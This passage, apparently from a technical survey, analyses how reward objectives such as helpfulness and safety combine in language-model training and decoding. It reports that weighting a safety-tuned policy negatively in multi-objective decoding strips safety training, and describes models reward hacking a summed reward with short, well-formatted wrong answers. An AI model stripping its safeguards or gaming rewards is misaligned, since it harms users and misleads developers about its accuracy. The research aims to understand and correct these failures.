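| Refusal | 0.01% | 88.1% | 21.2% | 44.0% |

Averaging the policies is equivalent to tossing a coin to decide which one to follow. Multiplying them favours replies that are not very unlikely under either policy, so the partial answer is more than three times as common as under averaging, although no fixed positive weights can make it the most common reply. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (Urain, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a product of policies as a logical AND. In robotics, one controller may head for a target while another avoids obstacles, and adding their proposed movements can leave the robot stuck or oscillating.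 A product favours movements that are reasonably likely under both.

The product is also sensitive to errors in very small probabilities. If the trained helpfulness policy refuses 0.1% of the time instead of 0.01%, almost nobody would notice the difference in that policy alone, but in the β = 0.1 example it raises the combined policy's refusal rate from 21% to 69%.

Without a KL penalty, the separate policies may not contain enough information to be combined. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four responses. One scores 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, another has the reverse scores, a third scores ½ on both, and the last scores 0 on both. The third response has the best average, but each unpenalised policy always produces the response that scores 1 on its reward. The policies would be the same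 if the third and fourth responses swapped scores, so no method that uses only the policies can tell which of those two is better. Under a KL penalty, an optimal policy gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce, and those probabilities reveal the scores up to a constant.

### When the optimal values add

The highest penalised value also fails to add in general, but it can miss in either direction. With β = 1, the gap is

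V(r₁ + r₂) − V(r₁) − V(r₂) = log( E[e^(r₁+r₂)] / (E[e^r₁] · E[e^r₂]) )

where the averages are taken over the reference policy's responses. For the three replies they are 3.109, 1.724 and 2.055, so the gap is 1.134 − 0.545 − 0.720, or about −0.13.

The gap's sign depends on whether e^r₁ and e^r₂ rise and fall together. In the example, the reply with the highest helpfulness score has the lowest safety score, so the mean of the products is smaller than the product of the means, and the gap is negative. If the two scores are independent under the reference policy, the gap is zero and the values add.

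The gap can be positive when the scores agree. If each reply's safety score were the same as its helpfulness score, the gap would be about +0.16, so a single policy could achieve more than the two separate values added together. This is possible because V(r₁) and V(r₂) each subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, while a single policy that serves both objectives incurs only one such penalty.

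Averaging the rewards instead of adding them removes this possibility:

V(½r₁ + ½r₂) − ½V(r₁) − ½V(r₂) = log Σ √(π₁(y) · π₂(y))

The sum on the right is 1 if the two policies are identical and less than 1 otherwise, so the gap is never positive. For the three replies, the gap is −0.066. The right-hand side is −½ times the Rényi divergence of order ½, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The average of the separate values therefore exceeds what one policy can achieve by an amount that depends only on how much the optimal policies differ.

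### Why value functions don't add over many steps

So far each response has been a single choice, but a language model produces text one token at a time, and each token affects which continuations are available. Reinforcement learning describes such problems with a value function V(s), the highest expected total reward from state s onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over actions a of { R(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) · V(s′) }

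where P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′. Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016), in *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the maximum makes this equation non-linear. The value function for R₁ + R₂ is therefore not V₁ + V₂, and in general there is no simple way to derive it from V₁ and V₂. Someone has to solve the new problem from the beginning.

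Saxe and colleagues use a class of problems in which something does add exactly. The agent chooses a probability distribution over next states and pays a KL penalty for departing from the system's passive behaviour. The Bellman equation then becomes linear in exp(V/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If two tasks differ only in their final rewards, r₁ and r₂, the solution for a final reward of

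λ · log(exp(r₁/λ) + exp(r₂/λ))

is the sum of the two exponentiated solutions. In this way, a simulated robot arm that had learned to reach individual points could immediately reach for a rectangle.

But this reward is close to the larger of the two scores, so it favours responses that achieve either goal, not necessarily both. With λ = 1, it gives the full answer 1.37, the refusal 1.34 and the partial answer 1.27. The partial answer scores lowest because it excels at neither objective. For a single choice, the optimal policy for this reward is a weighted average of the helpfulness and safety policies. The exact addition therefore solves a different problem from that of a developer who wants responses to be both helpful and safe.

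### How far off the sum can be

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, studied the sum that developers do want. They used an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. Their analysis uses the Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the optimal Q-functions for two rewards, and Q* is the one for their average, then

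½(Q₁ + Q₂) ≥ Q* ≥ ½(Q₁ + Q₂) − C

The average of the Q-functions is always at least as high as the true value. The excess is at most C, which sums the Rényi divergence between the two policies over future states, along the path where they disagree most. The researchers describe a related bound on the combined policy's performance as probably quite loose, but it still implies that policies combine well when they agree, or when the choices that affect either policy's reward do not affect the other's.

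Their robot experiments are consistent with this. In a simulation, one policy pushed a cylinder to a target horizontal position and another pushed it to a target vertical position. Adding the two policies' Q-functions brought the cylinder about as close to the combined target (mean errors of 0.09 to 0.15) as training on the combined task did (0.11 to 0.18). On a real robot arm, a policy for stacking Lego blocks hit an obstacle in all ten trials and stacked the blocks in three. Combined with a policy for avoiding the obstacle, it avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten. But these tasks were largely compatible, unlike helpfulness and safety on a dangerous request.

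Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, replaced the bound with an exact formula. For a reward b·r₁ + (1 − b)·r₂,

Q* = b·Q₁ + (1 − b)·Q₂ − C_b

The correction C_b satisfies its own Bellman-style equation:

C_b(s, a) = −αγ · E[ log ∫ π₁(a′|s′)^b · π₂(a′|s′)^(1−b) · exp(−C_b(s′, a′)/α) da′ ]

Here α is the strength of the entropy bonus and γ discounts future rewards. If the two policies favour different actions at a future state, the integral there is small, which makes the correction large. Hunt and colleagues use the term compositional optimism for leaving the correction out, because doing so assumes that both policies' best returns are achievable at once.

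A two-step example shows the effect of omitting the correction. Suppose a reply can have a general or a technical opening, and both the helpfulness policy and the safety policy choose each opening half the time. After a general opening, they continue identically. After a technical one, the helpfulness policy gives dangerous details 99% of the time and the safety policy 1% of the time. With b = ½ and α = γ = 1, the correction is 0 for the general opening and 1.61 for the technical one. Omitting it makes the combined policy choose the technical opening 50% of the time instead of 17%, and give dangerous details in 25% of replies instead of 8%.

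The correction has to be learned separately for each setting of the weights, and learning it becomes much harder with more than two objectives. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extended the correction to any reference policy and any bounded function of the rewards, such as a minimum. An exact correction therefore also exists when a developer multiplies helpfulness and safety scores, but it includes an extra term because the product is non-linear. In a small maze where the goal was to reach either of two walls, learning the correction took far fewer steps than solving the combined task directly.

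### Combining language models token by token

Shi and colleagues applied the multiplicative rule to language models. Their method, multi-objective decoding, takes policies that developers have already trained for separate objectives and combines them while generating text, with no further training. For complete responses, the rule is exact if each policy is optimal for its own reward under the same KL penalty and the weights add up to 1:

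π*(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ · π₂(y|x)^w₂

Rescaling these products into probabilities would require going through every possible response, so the method picks the next token with the highest product of probabilities, given the text so far. This is the same as picking the token with the highest weighted average of the models' logits, the raw scores from which they compute token probabilities.

The token-by-token version is an approximation. An optimal policy's log-probabilities are its Q-values divided by β, plus terms that are the same for every policy or for every token. Averaging logits is therefore equivalent to averaging Q-functions without the correction, so it ignores how much the policies will disagree later, as in the example of the two openings.

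*PoEM* (2026), which tests whether existing policies can predict the result of training on a combined reward, measures the cost of this approximation. The exact distribution and the token-by-token one are related by

π_exact(y) = π_token(y) · Z₁ · Z₂ · … / Z

where Z_t is the factor used to rescale the probabilities at step t. When the weights add up to 1, Z_t is 1 if the policies agree on the next token and smaller if they disagree. Weighting each sampled response by these factors recovers the exact distribution. The researchers did this for three combined rewards in two settings, with 64 responses to each of 16 prompts. The average combined reward barely changed. The exact product was also further than the token-by-token version from a policy trained on the combined reward, in all six cases.

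This suggests that the approximation wasn't the main source of error there. But the responses were only 96 tokens long, and reweighting 64 samples can't recover a good response that the decoder never produced. The separate policies may also have been too far from optimal for the exact formula to help. In one of the paper's two sets of policies, the best single policy predicted the combined rewards about as well as combining the policies did.

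Shi and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from imperfect policies. If each trained policy's log-probabilities are within L of the optimal policy's for every response, and the KL divergence from the reference policy to each of these policies is at most C, the loss in penalised value is at most

2 · e^C · L

With C = 1 the loss is at most 5.4L, and with C = 3 it is at most 40L. The condition on L is demanding because it applies even to responses that a policy almost never gives. In the earlier example, a refusal rate of 0.1% instead of 0.01% makes L about 2.

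In their 2024 experiments with Llama 2 7B, the method achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than averaging the models' parameters, when it weighted helpfulness, harmlessness and humour equally. It did worse than retraining on the weighted reward when balancing harmlessness and humour. The researchers also combined a coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general quality:

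| Model or weights (coding, safety, quality) | Reasoning score | Coding score | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model alone | 49.1 | 41.7 | 5 |
| Safety model alone | 48.3 | 26.2 | 0 |
| Quality model alone | 49.4 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| Roughly equal weights | 55.7 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 45.1 | 0.58 |

With equal weights, the combined model reasoned better than any of its component models and coded worse than all of them, even though its logits were exact weighted averages of theirs.

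The same method can remove safety training. Shi and colleagues gave a helpfulness-tuned policy a weight of 5 and a safety-tuned policy a weight of −4. The harmlessness score fell to −14.88, from −8.26 for the helpfulness policy alone, and the combined model answered a question about arson enthusiastically. A policy trained to avoid harm thus contains much of the information needed to produce harmful answers, and anyone who can read the logits of both models can use that information.

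Multiplying and averaging policies also give different results in practice. *LAPO* (2026) compares averaging logits with averaging probabilities for a base model and a fine-tuned one on 500 mathematics problems. Averaging logits solved up to 55.6% of the problems, averaging probabilities solved up to 50.6%, and the fine-tuned model alone solved 39.8%. With a 40% weight on the fine-tuned model, 80% of the answers were in the required format with averaged logits, compared with less than 5% with averaged probabilities.

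Another decoding method restores additivity by keeping the policy fixed when calculating values. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the reward a response would earn on each objective if the reference policy finished it. Because the same policy completes the response for every objective, a weighted sum of these values equals the value of the weighted sum of rewards. The method then chooses the next block of tokens to do well under the least favourable weights. However, the reference policy may finish a response badly, so these values can understate what a better policy would achieve from the same point.

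### Averaging the policies' parameters

Multi-objective decoding has to run every model for every token. *Rewarded soups* describes a method that needs less computation. It trains one policy per reward from the same starting model and then averages their parameters, much as WARM does for reward models. A developer can then change the balance between objectives without retraining. In the paper's 2023 experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, averaging produced trade-offs between two measures of summary quality that were close to those from training on weighted rewards. Measured over the whole range of trade-offs, the error on news articles was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for training on weighted rewards. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for averaging and 1.186 for training on weighted rewards.

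The theoretical case assumes that each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters θ. In the simplest version,

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i · ‖θ − θ_i‖²

where θ_i is the best setting for reward i and η_i is how quickly the reward falls as the parameters move away from it. As *Rewarded soups* proves, the best setting for a weighted sum of such rewards is then an average of the separate optima, with weights proportional to w_i · η_i. The right mixture therefore depends on the curvature of the rewards as well as on the developer's preferences. If the safety reward falls off three times as steeply as the helpfulness reward, an equal preference for the two calls for a 75:25 mixture of parameters.

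The assumption becomes less accurate if the curvature differs from one parameter to another, because a single mixing weight then can't suit all of them. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures for any parameter. If the objectives have equal weights and each policy is equally far behind on the other's reward, the loss from averaging is at most

(M − 1)² / (4(M + 1)²)

of that shortfall. This is about 3% for M = 2 and 17% for M = 10, provided the developer finds the best mixing weight.

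Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, illustrate the problem with two parameters, x and y:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²
r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The separate optima are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and their midpoint is (2, 0). But the average reward is highest at (2, −0.6), because r₂ is four times as sensitive to y as r₁ is. The average reward is −3.5 at the midpoint and −2.6 at the true optimum. Putting 71% of the mixing weight on the second policy would raise the average reward to about −2.86. Most of the loss in this example therefore comes from using the preference weights as mixing weights, and the rest is unavoidable for any point on the line between the two policies.

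Their remedy is to train each policy on a mixture of the two rewards from the start, for example 60:40 and 40:60, and then average the policies. In this example, the result is close to (2, −0.58). Policies trained on these mixtures are closer together than policies trained on one reward each, so the straight line between them passes nearer the true optimum. However, the developer can no longer keep the two objectives separate during training.

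Real networks aren't quadratic, and Shi and colleagues prove that, under a KL penalty, sometimes no mixture of the parameters gives the optimal policy. They describe an exception when the policies differ only in a final linear layer, where averaging the parameters is the same as averaging the logits. Averaging can fail badly if the policies differ in an attention layer, because reversing the signs of two of one model's attention matrices leaves its output unchanged but ruins the average.

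In recent work, Xie and colleagues combine the two approaches. They first build a merged model for the user's chosen balance of objectives, then adjust its token probabilities with a second merged model that estimates the value of each token. When they instead guided one fixed model, its results stayed within a narrow range of trade-offs however strong the guidance was. They also found that merging the value models gave better control and used less memory than running them separately and combining their predictions.

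*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a linear approximation of the network around its starting parameters to try to make the assumption behind averaging more accurate. Separate changes for helpfulness and verbosity can then be added. Mixing these changes generally gave a wider and smoother range of trade-offs than other methods, while training on mixed data gave only one trade-off per run. But verbosity is an easier second objective than safety, so this is limited evidence about conflicts over dangerous requests.

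### Best-of-N sampling

Everything so far has assumed that users receive a response drawn directly from the policy. Many systems instead use best-of-N sampling, in which the model produces N responses and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, show that this removes the linearity that makes ordinary expected reward simple. If C(y) is the probability that a random response from the policy scores no higher than y, the chance that best-of-N returns y is

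N · C(y)^(N−1) · π(y)

for continuous scores. C(y) itself depends on the policy, so the expected reward is no longer a linear function of π.

Suppose that some users select the more helpful of two replies and others select the safer one. With the scores from the dual-use example, the expected results are:

| Policy before selection | Helpfulness when selecting for it | Safety when selecting for it | Total |
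|---|---|---|---|
| Always the full answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always refuse | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Half full answers, half refusals | 0.775 | 0.80 | 1.575 |

If the objective were linear in the policy, the mixture would score 1.15, halfway between the other two. It scores much higher because half the time the two samples include one reply of each kind, and each user can then pick the one that suits them. If everyone instead selected the reply with the highest sum of scores, the mixture's expected total would be only 1.175. Selecting by the summed score therefore gives a different total from selecting by each score separately and adding the results.

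Takakura and colleagues give a similar example with responses on a scale from 0 to 1 and rewards of 1 − y² and 1 − (1 − y)². Without selection, the best policy for the average reward always answers 0.5 and scores 0.75 on each reward. With best-of-two sampling, the best policy spreads its answers evenly over the scale. Its average score on each reward is only 0.67 before selection, but 0.83 when users select for that reward. With more samples, the best policy concentrates more on the two extremes.

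To train such a policy, the researchers adapt GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. At each step, they replace a response's reward with the amount by which the final objective would change if that response became slightly more likely. This makes the problem approximately linear for one small update, after which they recalculate the rewards. They prove that the idealised method converges to the best possible policy, because the best-of-N objective, as a function of the policy, has no local maximum worse than the global one. The proof doesn't extend to the parameters of a neural network.

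The method was tested on a 7-billion-parameter model with separate helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, and the results were evaluated with larger reward models. It gave better trade-offs than ordinary training on the weighted sum with best-of-four sampling, but not without selection. The method therefore depends on someone selecting responses after training, and on what they select for. In the three-reply example, the half-and-half policy gives dangerous details in 50% of unselected replies, and in 75% if the user picks the more helpful of two.

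## What reinforcement learning does with a summed reward

A training run approaches the optimal policy through many small updates, each using only a few sampled responses per prompt. Suppose for now that every reward is valid, so a higher score always means a response is better on the quality that reward measures. Training on the sum can still go wrong, because the usual algorithms apply non-linear steps to the total before they update the model.

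For a fixed policy, the gradient of expected reward is linear in the reward, so the gradient for r₁ + r₂ is the sum of the gradients for r₁ and r₂. But after one update, separate runs on helpfulness, safety and their sum have different policies, which produce different responses. From then on, the update for the summed reward need not equal the sum of the updates in the other two runs.

### The advantage of a sum

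GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares a group of responses to the same prompt by turning each response's reward r into an advantage, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that response:

A(r) = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the mean preserves sums, but dividing by the standard deviation does not. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of two rewards within the group, and s is that of their total, then

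A(r₁ + r₂) = (s₁/s) · A(r₁) + (s₂/s) · A(r₂)
s² = s₁² + s₂² + 2 · Cov(r₁, r₂)

In general, this equals A(r₁) + A(r₂) only if s₁, s₂ and s happen to be the same. Suppose a model gives four replies to a mathematics question, with one reward for correctness and one for format:

| Reply | Correctness | Format | Total | Advantage of the total | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
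| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

When GRPO normalises the total, it reinforces the correct but badly formatted reply exactly as much as each of the two well-formatted but wrong ones, because all three have the same total. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that any two responses with the same total remain tied after that total is normalised. Normalising each reward before summing breaks the tie here because only one reply in four is correct while half are well formatted. Correctness therefore has the smaller standard deviation, and dividing by it gives correctness more weight.

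The denominator s causes a different problem when two rewards conflict. If helpfulness and safety move in opposite directions, their covariance is negative and the total hardly varies, so dividing by s magnifies whatever variation is left. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this as a reason to avoid normalising a sum. In this invented example, the two scores almost cancel:

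| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Total | Advantage of the total | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.58 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.58 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.73 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.58 | −0.01 |

A difference of 0.01 in one safety score, which could easily be noise, gives the third reply an advantage as large as the one a correct answer would get if the other three answers were wrong.

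Clipping is another source of non-linearity. PPO and GRPO stop pushing a response's probability further once it has moved a set distance, often 20%, from its value when the model produced the response. Suppose a response has an advantage of +2 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, and its probability has already risen by 30%. If the algorithm clipped each objective separately, the helpfulness term would stop pushing the probability up, but the safety term would still push it down. If the algorithm instead adds the advantages first, it clips the whole term because the total is +1, and nothing pushes the probability down.

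### Normalising each reward separately

In *GDPO*, researchers at NVIDIA proposed normalising each reward separately. Their method computes an advantage for each reward within the group, then adds the advantages, with optional weights. It then standardises the totals across all the prompts in the batch, so that updates don't grow as developers add more rewards. Without this last step, some runs failed to converge.

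Within one group, this is still a weighted sum of the original rewards, but each weight is divided by that reward's standard deviation, so the weights change from prompt to prompt. For a yes-or-no reward that a fraction p of the replies earn, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). If half of 16 replies are unsafe, a safe reply's safety advantage is 2.0 higher than an unsafe one's. If only one of the 16 is unsafe, the gap is 4.1. Rare failures therefore get more weight, which seems desirable for safety.

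The researchers compared the methods on tool calling, where a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had to call the right software tools and lay out its reply correctly. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Training method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

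The third row shows the only method whose advantages add exactly, but its model never learned the format, so exact additivity did not make training better here. A likely reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, while the format reward was either 0 or 1. When replies in a group differ only in format, dividing by the standard deviation scales that difference up to match the reward differences in other groups. Without the division, it stays small compared with the differences in correctness that drive most other updates.

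GDPO's advantage over ordinary GRPO was smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format. None of the tasks involved helpfulness or safety.

Separate normalisation doesn't remove every tie. *GDPO* gives an example with three replies, in which one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1), and states that the method would produce non-zero advantages. Each reward does have non-zero advantages on its own, but the second reward is exactly 1 minus the first, so the advantages cancel when the two are weighted equally. If safety is the exact opposite of helpfulness on some prompt, the model learns nothing from that prompt unless the developer gives one of them more weight.

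Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies trivial differences within a group, as it does across a dataset. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies why agents' reasoning collapses during training, proves that the division makes updates disproportionately noisy when rewards hardly vary. If four replies to a cooking question have safety scores of 0.98, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, the normalised scores are −1, 1, −1 and 1, the same as if two of the replies had been dangerous.

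Safety may also need more influence than the other rewards. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents to assist caregivers, lists among GDPO's limitations that safety is only one of five normalised rewards. A reply can therefore offset a poor safety score with high scores on the other four.

### Adding gradients instead of rewards

In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li and colleagues compute separate gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness instead of summing the rewards, then look for a direction that improves both. They start from an older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Because this lets the smallest gradient dominate, they first divide each gradient by its length.

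Suppose a model has two parameters, a helpfulness gradient of (4, 0) and a safety gradient of (−1, 1). For a small step, the changes in each objective are proportional to these numbers:

| Update | Direction | Change in helpfulness | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gradients | (3, 1) | 12 | −2 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| MGDA with gradients of equal length | (0.15, 0.35) | 0.59 | 0.21 |

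Following the summed gradient makes the model less safe because the helpfulness gradient is larger, while both alternatives improve helpfulness and safety. On one of their two datasets, Li and colleagues' method scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness. Plain MGDA scored 7.34 and 5.94, and Safe RLHF scored 5.02 and 1.83. Li and colleagues used only the last layer's gradients to save memory.

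Once the two gradients point in opposite directions, no direction improves both helpfulness and safety, so the method stops. Where it stops depends on the path that training took, so the developer has not chosen the trade-off explicitly.

### When the total rises and accuracy falls

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show that training on a sum of valid rewards can make a model less accurate. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. The model earned up to one point each for a correct answer, the right format and staying under a length limit, with equal weight on each. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

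Since the total is a plain sum, the other two rewards must have together gained about 0.70 points while accuracy lost 0.17. The model had learned to write short, neat, wrong answers, which earn two points out of three. The researchers call this aggregation-induced reward hacking. No single reward was faulty, because the answers really were short and well formatted.

GRPO makes it hard to recover from this. If all eight replies in a group are short, neat and wrong, they get the same total reward, so every advantage is zero. As accuracy falls, more groups have no correct reply for the model to learn from. If every question were equally difficult, about 9% of groups would have no correct reply at 25.8% accuracy, compared with 47% at 9.0% accuracy.

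The same thing happened when the researchers trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents, with rewards for correctness and for citations. In one case, the answer, Rob Davies, was in the documents. The model cited the relevant document and wrote fluently about a government department, but never gave the name.

### Adaptive weights

Yuan, Fan and colleagues' remedy is to recalculate the weights during training. For each reward, they track the recent mean μ, the standard deviation σ and the latest change in the mean, Δ. They then multiply three factors:

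Shortfall: log(1 + exp(5(μ̄ − μ))), where μ̄ is the average of μ over all the rewards
Volatility: 1 + σ/μ
Stagnation: log(1 + exp(−5Δ))

The first factor is large when a reward lags behind the others, the second when it is unstable, and the third when it has stopped improving or is getting worse. Each reward's weight is proportional to the product of these factors, and the weights average 1.

Suppose the accuracy reward averages 0.10, the format and length rewards each average 0.95, and none of these averages is changing. If we treat all three as yes-or-no rewards, the weights are about 2.87 for accuracy and 0.07 for each of the others. A wrong answer that meets the format and length requirements then earns 0.13 points, while a correct answer that fails both earns 2.87.

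The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. DRBO is an earlier method, and the version used here raises the weights of rewards that have recently improved.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
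| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with fixed weights made the model much worse at mathematics, while adaptive weights made it better. Yet the fixed-weight model scored higher on the unweighted mean of the three criteria, which is what it was trained to maximise. On AIME, the hardest set, it averaged 1.94 points out of 3 with 7% of its answers correct, while the adaptive model averaged 1.16 points with 32% correct. The failure therefore lies partly in how the developers defined the sum.

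Training with fixed weights also failed to maximise that sum, since DRBO scored higher on all three criteria. Accuracy also depended on the algorithm. With the same rewards and fixed equal weights, it averaged 37.5% under GRPO, 52.5% under GDPO and 54.3% under PPO. The GDPO and PPO results were still slightly below the untrained model. Adaptive weights raised GDPO to 57.2% and PPO to 57.8%.

The experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from adapting the weights and how much from simply favouring accuracy. The researchers tested fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other rewards, which gave an accuracy of 45.9%. But the adaptive rule can favour accuracy far more strongly, and the paper doesn't compare it with an equally extreme fixed weighting or with training on accuracy alone. The main results also come from single runs. When the researchers changed one setting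 of the adaptive method at a time, its average accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7%, although even the lowest figure is well above the result for fixed weights.

Adaptive weights brought only small gains when the rewards agreed, because the choice of weights matters less when rewards rise together. For open-ended conversation, the researchers used ArmoRM's heads for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which are highly correlated. Adaptive weights raised the mean score from 78.9 to 79.5.

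The researchers leave safety training to future work, and their rule could be risky there. Suppose 98% of a model's replies are safe and 60% are helpful, and neither figure is changing. The rule then gives safety a weight of about 0.28 and helpfulness a weight of 1.72. An unsafe but helpful reply would earn about six times as much as a safe but unhelpful one, because safety is nearly solved. The weight on safety would rise again only after safety got worse. Developers can multiply the weights by fixed priorities, which would help if the priority for safety were high enough.

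### Paying for one quality only when another is present

*GDPO* describes a simpler remedy, which is to make one reward conditional on another. The researchers first tried lowering the weight on length in a mathematics task. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often the model broke the length limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They then paid the length reward only for correct answers. For yes-or-no rewards, the total becomes

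correctness + correctness × length

The second term is an interaction, so the total is no longer additive in the two qualities. A short wrong answer now earns nothing. On AIME, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model gave these results:

| Training | Length reward | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Unconditional | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | Unconditional | 53.1% | 0.2% |
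| GRPO | Only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The conditional reward improved accuracy under both algorithms but led to more long answers. It also made the effect of changing the weights more predictable.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a similar result for a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching. The reward added points for matching the correct answer and for relying on the retrieved text, and subtracted points for excessive searches, repeated queries and badly formed commands. After about 500 steps, the model's answers exactly matched the correct ones on 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed around step 1,302. Verma suspected that replies were being cut short and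 doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again.

Verma's solution was a gate:

reward = F + F · σ(F) · (bonuses − penalties)

Here F runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the answer matches the correct one, and σ is the logistic function. If a wrong answer has behaviour worth 0.5 points, the plain sum gives it 0.5 and the gated reward gives it nothing. The gate opens gradually, so an answer with F = 0.5 gets 31% of its bonuses and a perfect answer gets 73%. When Verma removed only the gate from the final set-up, training continued but the results were worse. When all the bonuses and penalties were removed, leaving only correctness, the model collapsed into pointless searching.

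The gate blocks penalties as well as bonuses, so a completely wrong answer isn't penalized for a dozen wasted searches. That may be acceptable for a search agent, but with helpfulness and safety it would matter which score gates the other. If a developer gated the harm penalty behind helpfulness, an unhelpful response could be harmful without being penalized. Gating the helpfulness reward behind safety avoids this, and OpenAI's product of the two scores has a similar effect.

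Verma also tried normalising each of the five components separately, in a method called GDPO that was developed independently of NVIDIA's method of the same name. Four versions failed to beat the gated reward. Verma attributes this to correlation between the components. Replies that search well tend to rely on the retrieved text and also to incur a larger cost penalty, so the normalised cost penalty partly cancels the normalised bonus. A simpler explanation, which Verma also gives for the fourth version, is that correctness has too little influence when the five components are equal in size. One version crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so these runs are weak evidence against separate normalisation in general.

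### How errors add up

Real reward models make mistakes, and training seeks out responses that score well because of them. Suppose a learned score is r = t + e, where t is the true quality of a response and e is the model's error. Suppose also that, over the possible responses to a prompt, t and e are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero. If a developer selects a response with a score of r, the expected error in that score is

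E[e | r] = r · Cov(e, r) / Var(r) = r · Var(e) / (Var(t) + Var(e))

The last fraction is the error share, the part of a high score expected to be error. If true quality has a variance of 1 and error has a variance of 0.25, the error share is 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

Now add a helpfulness score and a safety score, each with these variances and with independent errors. Suppose the true qualities have a correlation of −0.5, so that more helpful responses tend to be less safe. The variance of the true total is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the variance of the total error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The error share is

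0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 33%

Each model has an error share of 20%, but their sum has one of 33%. The true qualities partly cancel and the errors do not. The result depends on how far the objectives conflict:

| Correlation between true helpfulness and true safety | Error share of the sum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 0 | 20% |
| −0.5 | 33% |
| −0.9 | 71% |

These figures use invented variances and are not estimates for real reward models, but they suggest that a summed score is least reliable on the prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict most, even if each model is equally accurate on every prompt. Shared errors make the sum even less reliable. If both models overrate the same responses by the same amount, for example because both favour longer responses, error's share of the variance in the summed score rises from 33% to 50% at a correlation of −0.5.

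For example, if a developer picks the response with the highest summed score out of 16, that score will on average be about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of −0.5 and independent errors, the chosen response has an expected score of 2.16, of which 1.44 is true quality and 0.72 is error.

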